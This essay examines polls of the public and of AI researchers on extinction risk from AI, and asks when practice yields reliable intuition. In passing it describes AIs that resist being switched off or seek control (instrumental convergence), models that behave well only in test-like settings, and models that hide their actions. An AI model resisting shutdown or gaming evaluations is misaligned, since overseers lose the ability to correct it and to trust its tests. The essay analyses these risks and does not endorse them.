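People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction are not always concerned about it either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. As with AI researchers, a stated belief about extinction seems to have little connection with everyday priorities.

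Politico's scale comes closer to measuring probability, but its labels have no fixed values, and neither does "plausible" in the survey of language researchers. If most AI researchers would call a 5% risk "moderate" or higher, their answers could look much like the public's.

Numerical estimates from laypeople would be easier to compare, but they vary widely. In earlier research, Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while their median was about 15%. Audiences who choose to hear the case for danger can give much higher estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the 89 people at Harvard who completed both surveys gave a median of 70% after the talk for the risk from unrestrained AI development.

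The September polls also came at an unusual moment. Landymore recounts that a researcher at the frontier lab Anthropic had just resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives" and saying that the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Quinnipiac mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" when introducing its results.

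These polls therefore do not show what people felt about AI before they heard anyone's arguments. Some respondents may have been afraid because people who build AI had told them to be. About half of those in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Deferring to people who know the systems may be sensible, but to the extent that the public's fear comes from builders, it is not independent support for the builders who are worried.

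Fear of extinction was nevertheless common before September. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. In a smaller YouGov survey in late 2024, the total was 36%. YouGov (2025) reported that concern had risen again since March of that year. Because the polls worded their questions differently, we can't tell how much of Quinnipiac's 73% the warnings produced. Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question from its March poll, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The warnings may have frightened people about the distant future without changing their view of AI in ordinary life.

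Politics has affected lay opinion too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could see the same advances in AI and hear the same warnings, but President Trump, whom conservatives are more likely to trust, had dismissed the fears. A gut reaction to clever machines would not by itself explain why liberals but not conservatives became more worried. Still, 60% of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk.

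When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results fit the panel's finding that lay pessimism doesn't require a belief in very powerful AI. A layperson who fears misuse is partly judging people, not AI systems. The AI researchers in the UCL survey also named malicious use more often than any other worry, so the two groups are closer on this point than headlines about a frightened public suggest.

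Laypeople also want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. AI researchers were more evenly divided in 2023, but most researchers in a 2026 survey also wanted to slow or stop frontier development, so the gap may now be small.

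### Does understanding or using AI change the fear?

The limited evidence suggests that people who know more about AI fear it more, which is not what we would expect if laypeople feared it only because they did not understand it. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that in YouGov's survey of 1,110 adults in November and December 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. That group was probably small, and its members may have known less than they claimed. Some may also have read about AI because they were already worried about it.

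Marketing researchers have studied the related question of who is most willing to use AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) first reports four surveys, in which people expected those who understand AI better to be more receptive to it. In cross-country data and six further studies, however, people with lower AI literacy, meaning a poorer understanding of AI, were typically more receptive. The researchers attribute this to a sense of magic. People who understand AI less feel more awe when it does something that seems to require uniquely human qualities. As this explanation would predict, the effect differed for tasks that do not seem to need such qualities.

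This result concerns willingness to use AI, and someone can happily let a chatbot write a poem while still thinking that its successors may be dangerous. Tully and colleagues found that differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or in how much they feared its impact on humanity, did not explain the link. Their work therefore gives no reason to think that teaching people about AI would calm them, though such teaching might make them less eager to use it.

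Pew's comparison is also harder to interpret because consumers who understand AI better are less enthusiastic about using it, while experts understand AI better than the public does and are much more excited about it. Something other than knowledge may therefore make the experts enthusiastic, such as the interests that led them into the field or the benefits they expect from it. This inference is tentative because a well-informed consumer knows far less than someone who trains models, and wanting to use a product differs from expecting AI to be good for the country.

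AI use has spread quickly, but the public as a whole has not become more comfortable with it. Loakman and Lin cite an estimate that about a tenth of the world's adults had used ChatGPT by 2025. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans believed AI does more harm than good in 2026, up from 31% in 2025 and close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Views worsened especially among young adults. News about AI also changed over this period, so personal use may have reassured some people even as the news alarmed them.

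Comparing users with non-users does not solve this problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down answers from about 1,300 adults in each of two survey waves by how much they use AI. This can show whether heavy users are less worried, but not whether using AI made them so, because people whom AI worries may avoid it. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same people's fears before and after they started using a chatbot, preferably choosing at random who got one.

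## Which researchers worry more, and did experience make them so?

About half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' general extinction question in 2023 gave a chance of at least 10%. All of them had recently published on AI, so working in the field can't explain why they disagreed. But they have different kinds of experience. Some researchers train the strongest models, while others study theory or work with small models at a university. A few specialise in how AI could go wrong, and many have hardly read about it. Worry correlates with some of these differences, though this may only mean that worried people choose different jobs.

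### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about a tenth took part. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the survey.

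Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this seeing AI as a controllable tool. People in the opposite cluster, who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control by themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those who saw AI as a tool also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

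The average ratings differed by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
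| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, and the safety researchers answered differently. However, there were at most about ten safety researchers, and perhaps only seven, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh. Safety researchers also leaned towards thinking that existing methods could produce AGI, while the others leaned against it, so some of the disagreement about danger may be about capability. Field's results appeared in 2025, and AI progress since then may have changed some of these answers.

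The clusters are also looser than their labels suggest. Of all respondents, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention even if some people exaggerate it.

Field also asked how well respondents knew various concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals. For example, an AI that is trying to cure a disease and another that is trying to make money would both do better if nobody switched them off and if they had more computers. If the idea is correct, an AI does not need a hostile goal to resist its operators. Only 21% of the respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard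 of it or had only heard of it. (In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% "had heard of" it, which makes the experts look more ignorant than they were.)

The respondents who worried least were also the least familiar with these concepts. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than disagreeing with it. But knowing instrumental convergence had only a weak correlation (−0.23) with thinking catastrophic risks overstated, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Among those who knew the concept, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Worry may also come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job, and they may account for much of the correlation.

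The opposite argument, that people may worry because they don't understand the technology, is no better than Field's. It would rest on the same survey, in which Field found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. But knowing such terms is a poor measure of hands-on experience. One of the concepts was the Markov random field, a statistical model, and an engineer can train large language models for years without using one.

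If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, reading the arguments should reduce it. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four texts at random. Three were warnings: a passage on AI by Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, roughly 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading also gives people much less familiarity with the arguments than knowing the literature would.

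### Does thinking about the danger increase worry?

AI Impacts' 2023 survey addresses a related question with a larger sample. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought about this "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. When respondents divided their probability among five long-run outcomes, both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad one. The median for an extremely good outcome was 15% among those who had thought more and 10% among those who had thought less.

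One of the published tables overstates the difference. It gives the share who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10% as 71% among the 1,113 respondents who had thought more, and 34% among the 621 who had thought less. The 71% can't be right, because a group whose median is 5% can't have most of its members above 10%. AI Impacts appears to have swapped this figure with the one for extremely good outcomes, which is 41%. Using 41% brings the two groups together to about 38%, which matches the whole sample. So people who had thought more about the subject were probably only a little more worried, and their worry may have come before the thinking.

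In the survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median answer to the extinction questions, 5%. Neither time in the field nor citation count significantly affected when respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task. If each year of practice pushed researchers' forecasts in the same direction, veterans would differ from newcomers. But the effect could occur mostly in the first year or two, before people publish, and years in the field are only a rough measure of time spent building systems.

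### Inside the frontier labs

The AI Impacts category of "industry" includes both people who train frontier models and people who improve a retailer's recommendations. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) distinguished frontier lab researchers from others in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had done so before, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Some people expect such AI to cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better successor more quickly than the last.

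Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make the other risks worse by speeding them all up and leaving people less time to understand what they had built. Most of the frontier researchers saw a clear path to it through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will prove groundbreaking. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Still, most of the people who expressed little concern were academics.

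The interviewees offered several explanations. A former frontier researcher thought the main one was having seen firsthand how fast AI had progressed. People inside the labs remember what models could do two years earlier, and they remember the mistaken arguments that progress would stop. On this account, hands-on experience informs people's intuitions and makes them more worried. It has to be experience with the strongest models, because academics train models too.

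Other explanations had more to do with the workplace. Academics described a culture where people are rewarded for criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI. One student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the labs, by contrast, leaders encourage such discussions. Lab employees also said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs, which would mean they held their views before they arrived. The more sceptical interviewees suspected the labs of exaggerating to please investors.

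The four former lab researchers help a little in choosing between these explanations, because they had seen progress from the inside but no longer worked at the labs. They had mixed views on whether the path was clear. If inside experience were enough to convince people, we might expect them to agree with their former colleagues. But the sample is only four people, and they may have left before the most striking progress.

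The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself. They recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating their own job above all others, but the interviews included only seven current employees, too few to establish that.

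Many more lab employees have since publicly expressed concern by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement on automated AI research. The signatories were not all safety specialists. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, as well as Anthropic's chief executive.

Their request for tools to pace AI development nevertheless commits them to little. They gave no probability and did not mention extinction, so a researcher could sincerely sign the request whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

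Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Others connected their concern to their work. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. These comments show that working with the strongest models can leave people more worried, but not how often it does, because employees whose work had reassured them had little reason to sign.

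Two researchers at frontier labs publicly estimated the risk of human extinction from AI in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI to do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He spoke after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned over similar concerns. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that the estimate covers the next ten years and that Hubinger considers current risks low. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety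 risk*. He was speaking in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit that was collecting warnings from current and former lab employees.

Many of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave an estimate of at least 10%. Hubinger's estimate is more extreme because it is the chance that everyone will die within a single decade.

Hubinger's work gives him detailed knowledge of current models, which he thinks pose little risk. His 10% estimate is about systems that nobody has built yet. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that non-technical people will hear such a number as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold builds infrastructure for AI systems, so both people in this dispute have technical experience.

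### The most worried group

People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023, to 95%.

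The comparison isn't exact because the summit question didn't mention AI, so someone who feared nuclear war would have included it, as at least one respondent did. Several also thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely than extinction, and some added that disempowerment need not be a disaster if human values survived. The median person at the summit gave AGI, defined as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, an even chance of arriving by 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

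We can't tell from these answers whether knowing the subject makes people worry. The organisers acknowledged that they skewed the sample by inviting people who had made careers of preventing such disasters. Someone who studied the arguments and put the risk at one in a thousand would probably have chosen a different career. The group also included people who work on policy and on other dangers, so many of its members may never have trained a model.

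### How selection can imitate experience

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joined them, not from what membership did to them. For example, suppose that 1,000 students are choosing a career and 20% of them worry about AI catastrophe. Suppose also that 5% of the 200 worried students go into AI, compared with 10% of the 800 unworried ones, because fewer of the worried students want to help build something they fear. The field then gains 10 worried people and 80 unworried ones.

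If someone then surveys the new researchers, 11% will be worried, compared with 190 of the 910 people who chose other careers, or 21%. Nobody in the example has changed their mind, but it looks as if working on AI had cut people's worry in half, perhaps because they learned how the systems really work or because they grew complacent.

Selection into safety work runs in the opposite direction. Suppose that half of the 10 worried researchers specialise in safety, but only 5% of the 80 unworried ones do. Five of the nine safety specialists (56%) are then worried, compared with five of the other 81 researchers (6%). Surveys of the two groups would wrongly suggest that studying the danger makes people afraid of it and that building AI reassures them.

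In real careers, selection also affects who joins a lab and who leaves. The "deep believers" who join frontier labs expect very powerful AI. Like the researchers in University College London's survey who considered AGI inevitable, they can be both more excited and more worried than their colleagues elsewhere. When a worried researcher such as Coxon resigns, the average worry among staff falls, even though none of those who remain has become calmer.

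This makes it hard to isolate the effects of experience by comparing groups at one moment. Each round of the AI Impacts survey also used a new sample of researchers, so the results can show how opinion in the field shifted but not how individuals changed as they gained experience. It would be more informative to follow the same students from before their first machine learning course into their careers.

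### Three scientists with similar experience

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both changed their minds about AI danger in 2023, after decades in the field. Selection into the profession cannot explain such a late change, and both have described what prompted it.

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a talk that year in which he gave two main reasons for abandoning this view. Large language models have far fewer connections than a brain, but he estimated that they know a thousand times as much as a person. Many copies of a model can also run on different machines and share whatever any one of them learns, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly to each student.

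In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) contrasted digital computers with more brain-like machines, which could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of their own hardware. Digital computers need far more energy, but different computers can run exactly the same model, so the model can keep running after any one machine fails.

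Hinton also told The Spectator (*Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*) that he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that this might be a much better form of intelligence than ours, and that if so it would replace us. Until then he had more or less ignored the existential threat. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying he had "suddenly switched" his views.

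Anyone with access to PaLM could have seen it explain a joke, even without having trained a model. But a layperson might not have been surprised, because they might assume that a computer that can talk can also understand jokes. Hinton's experience had led him to expect less of such systems, and it also allowed him to see how much the result mattered. If he is right about the danger now, his decades of practice had given him a mistaken intuition but also helped him recognise the evidence against it.

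Bengio's account is similar. He had known the argument for years without being persuaded, and ChatGPT changed his mind. In both cases, the systems mainly changed the researcher's forecast about capability. Hinton revised his view of whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and Bengio revised his view of how soon it would. Neither describes being alarmed by a model that had turned against its users, and their reasons for expecting very capable AI to be dangerous still came largely from argument. Hinton, for example, worried that an AI able to set its own subgoals would find that getting more control helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

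Both men remain involved in the debate. In September 2026 they joined researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic in publishing *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

Yann LeCun has experience comparable to Hinton's and Bengio's and has seen the same advances. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. His view does not seem to have changed much since, and in May 2026 he told Axios he still thought human-level AI was some way off. Because he expects less from current methods than they do, impressive demonstrations need not change his view of the danger.

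These three scientists did not all reach the same conclusion after decades of building AI systems. We also can't tell from cases like theirs how many researchers have moved in each direction, because the press is more likely to cover a famous scientist who starts warning about human extinction than a researcher who gradually stops worrying after five years of training models.

### Exposure to arguments alone

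Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of new systems. The Harvard event of March 2026 can show how arguments alone affect people's views. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

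*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote themselves, breaks down the changes by how much people had already heard or read about the arguments. One person who had heard nothing is left out here:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
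| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An hour of argument raised relative newcomers' estimates by 10 points or more, although they had gained no new experience of AI systems. People who knew the arguments well changed their estimates less, as we would expect if they had already taken the arguments into account. The experts' estimates fell, but that result comes from only two people.

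The size of these changes is uncertain. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Forty others answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the results exaggerate the event's effect.

Before the Harvard talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who barely knew them. In the AI Impacts and Field surveys, familiarity went with somewhat more worry. The results may differ because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newcomers who weren't already worried would mostly have stayed at home, and their absence could hide a link that exists in the wider population.

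"Expert level" at Harvard meant familiarity with the arguments, not with machine learning, so a philosopher who had never trained a model could have counted as an expert. The event therefore can't show whether people who build AI respond to the arguments differently from others. Field's machine learning experts barely changed their views after reading a warning. Hands-on experience may have made them harder to persuade, but the difference between them and the Harvard audience may also have nothing to do with experience. Field's experts read one short text as part of a survey, while the Harvard audience had chosen to come and listened for an hour.

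## When does practice in a field produce reliable intuition?

Surveys can't easily show whether experience changed researchers' views or is only correlated with them. Studies of other professions offer another approach, because psychologists broadly agree on when practice produces reliable intuitions. Builders' intuitions about a particular judgement are probably good if machine learning offers that kind of practice for it. Otherwise, years of experience may have made them more confident without making them more accurate.

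The 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe skilled intuition as a kind of recognition, in which a cue brings back stored information that supplies the answer. They agreed on these conditions despite opposite experiences with intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt he could predict how each would do after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

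Fire commanders' work meets both conditions. A burning building very likely shows some sign before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether he read the signs correctly. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't describe how they knew. By questioning them about particular cases, researchers found a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

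Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent many years studying experts' predictions and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, since large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. They make a similar argument about stock picking, where a share's price already reflects any public sign that it will rise.

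A person can't tell whether an intuition is reliable by how certain it feels, since a lucky guess may feel as certain as a skilled judgement. The same person can also be skilled at one task and unskilled at the next, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise" and consider the rule among professionals. For example, an auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud. Professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements are especially likely to be overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

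### Feedback that misleads

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, calls a learning environment "kind" if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or misleading. In his best-known example of a wicked environment, a physician in early 20th-century New York was famous for feeling patients' tongues and diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. His predictions always came true because he carried the disease from one patient to the next on his unwashed hands.

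In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call a learning environment kind when the setting where a person learns closely matches the setting where they apply the lesson. Suppose a manager hires only people who do well on a test. She never sees how those who failed would have performed, so her experience is incomplete however long she has been in the job. If the local university lowers its standards without her knowledge, her experience also becomes outdated. Predictions beyond the range of what a person has observed suffer from a similar mismatch. However, a changing environment can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons.

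The task can matter more than the expert's training. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different domains. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The experts who did well tended to work on predictable problems, get good feedback, and judge things that stay the same rather than things that change.

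Someone who works with AI models judges both things that stay fixed and behaviour. A model's internal numbers usually don't change after training, but predicting what it will do among millions of users means forecasting behaviour, which is more like a clinical psychologist's work than a livestock judge's. Developers also keep replacing their models, so part of what an engineer learned about the last one may no longer apply.

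### Will a training run converge?

Engineers get their best feedback on training itself. A model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, should fall during training and then level off. Sometimes it jumps, and sometimes it never recovers. Engineers can see the loss at every step, so a mistake may show up within minutes or days. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training a language model, describes a team that tracked jumps in the loss along with two other signals, including the gradient norm, which is roughly the size of the correction computed at each training step. The team went back to an earlier saved version of the model only when a jump was wide and harmful. Engineers can learn to recognize such jumps through practice.

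The cues are not always good. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers models with up to 375 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), finds that the gradient norm gives little warning of a jump, because it rises so shortly beforehand that the rise may be part of the jump. Chance also matters. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs that differed only in their random starting point, and two of them failed. But when the researchers trained on clean data from 20 starting points, no run failed at any model size they studied. An engineer could therefore learn that bad data makes failure more likely without being able to predict each run, just as a poker player learns which bets are good without winning every hand. Kahneman and Klein count poker among the environments where skill can develop.

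There may be a better cue than the ones engineers usually watch. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), a specially designed measure matched all seven loss spikes in a model of about 10 million parameters. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the cause of such spikes in large runs as an open question. Engineers' intuitions are therefore probably more reliable for small runs, which they can repeat many times, than for the largest and most expensive ones.

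This skill is little help in judging danger. The loss measures how well a model does its training task, and a run can converge smoothly and still produce a model that deceives its users.

### Will a benchmark fall within a year?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. Someone who forecasts when a model will solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks gets clear feedback, but it can take a year to arrive. If she makes one forecast a year, she has only ten results after a decade. She could forecast twenty benchmarks at once, but a single strong model may solve many of them in the same month, so she would learn much less than from twenty independent results.

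Weather forecasters, who routinely state numerical probabilities and receive detailed feedback, are very well calibrated, according to *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009). Exposure alone is not enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one experiment they were no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention. An engineer who reads about new benchmark scores every week but never writes down a prediction may learn as little as the dealers did.

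Experience carries over from one year to the next if scores rise steadily, because people can learn the trend, which makes the environment fairly kind. The old trend misleads them if a new training method suddenly speeds up progress. Builders may have an advantage because they may hear of such a method early, but the scores are usually public, so a layperson who follows them closely gets much of the same feedback.

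Older research looked at predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, a question with much slower feedback. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 such predictions and reported that they couldn't tell those of experts from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The finding is therefore no evidence that AI researchers lack special insight into the timing. AI Impacts, in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, judges AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially fairly informative. It suspects that they tend to be too early, partly because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become experts in it. Forecasting tournaments test more directly whether people who build AI predict its progress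 better than others do.

### Will a model misbehave in deployment?

Engineers who have released several models probably have good intuitions about faults that come to light within hours of release, such as rude replies or obviously invented facts. Other faults emerge slowly or never. A user who receives subtly wrong medical advice may not find out, and users have no reason to complain about actions that a model has hidden. People who learn from their own experience also tend to neglect rare events, which include some of the most harmful kinds of misbehaviour.

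Developers' own actions distort the feedback further. Wright and colleagues repeat the example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. Those customers then leave small tips, which seems to confirm his guess. A developer who suspects that a model is dangerous may hold it back or retrain it, and so never learn what the original would have done. After retraining, the model may pass every test because the fault is gone, or because it has learned to behave well only in situations that resemble tests. Passing would make the developer more confident in either case, so the environment is wicked in Hogarth's sense.

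An engineer's experience of how one AI system misbehaves carries over only partly to other systems. Knowing which requests tend to confuse one chatbot probably helps with its successor. It helps less with a system that works unsupervised for days and has access to bank accounts, because that system can go wrong in ways the engineer has not seen.

### Will people keep control of systems more capable than themselves?

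No one has yet had to control a system that surpasses people at everything that matters for power, so no one has received feedback on their intuitions about controlling one. Today's models may offer valid cues, but nobody has had the chance to learn which ones they are. Researchers can practise by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, and they may learn something from the results within days. But they would then have to extend the lesson far beyond the range they had observed, and if control failed badly enough, they might not get a second attempt.

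Kahneman and Klein mention skilled firefighters who met a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding of the structural supports had suffered unexpected damage. Their experience of ordinary fires had not taught them how such a building behaves. An engineer who has corrected the faults of a hundred models could be in the same position with the first model that can resist correction.

The question is also only partly technical, because whether people keep control will depend on what companies and governments do over many years. That makes it similar to the forecasts on which Tetlock's experts did no better than newspaper readers. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* cites a warning from Critch that expertise in AI or nuclear engineering does not make someone an expert in reasoning about human extinction. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat superior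 and reproducible performance as part of expertise, but note that some researchers rely on credentials or reputation instead. If expertise requires such performance, nobody, including Turing Award winners, is yet an expert on this question.

When nobody can check judgements against outcomes, Wright and colleagues recommend at least checking that they are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The engineer whose premises implied a 40% risk would then have to revise those premises to keep her estimate of 1%. But coherence would not make her accurate. In two of Wright's earlier experiments, people with more coherent probabilities were no better calibrated.

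### Do laypeople have practice of their own?

Even if builders lack good practice on some of these questions, laypeople may seem worse off, since they appear to meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. This is clearly true of training runs. A schoolteacher looking at a graph of the loss doesn't know what to look for and has never found out how such a run ended. She is also at a disadvantage in predicting misbehaviour, although as a user she may notice faults that the developers missed.

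The objection is much weaker on control, because builders don't meet the conditions for reliable intuition there either. It gives no reason to trust the engineer's intuition over the teacher's, but the teacher's could still be wrong. Kahneman and Klein note that people without skill often answer an easier question instead, without noticing. People told that Julie read fluently at age four and asked to guess her university grades choose grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Similarly, the teacher may judge future AI by how menacing the machines in films seemed, and the engineer may judge it by how clumsy the model she debugged this morning was.

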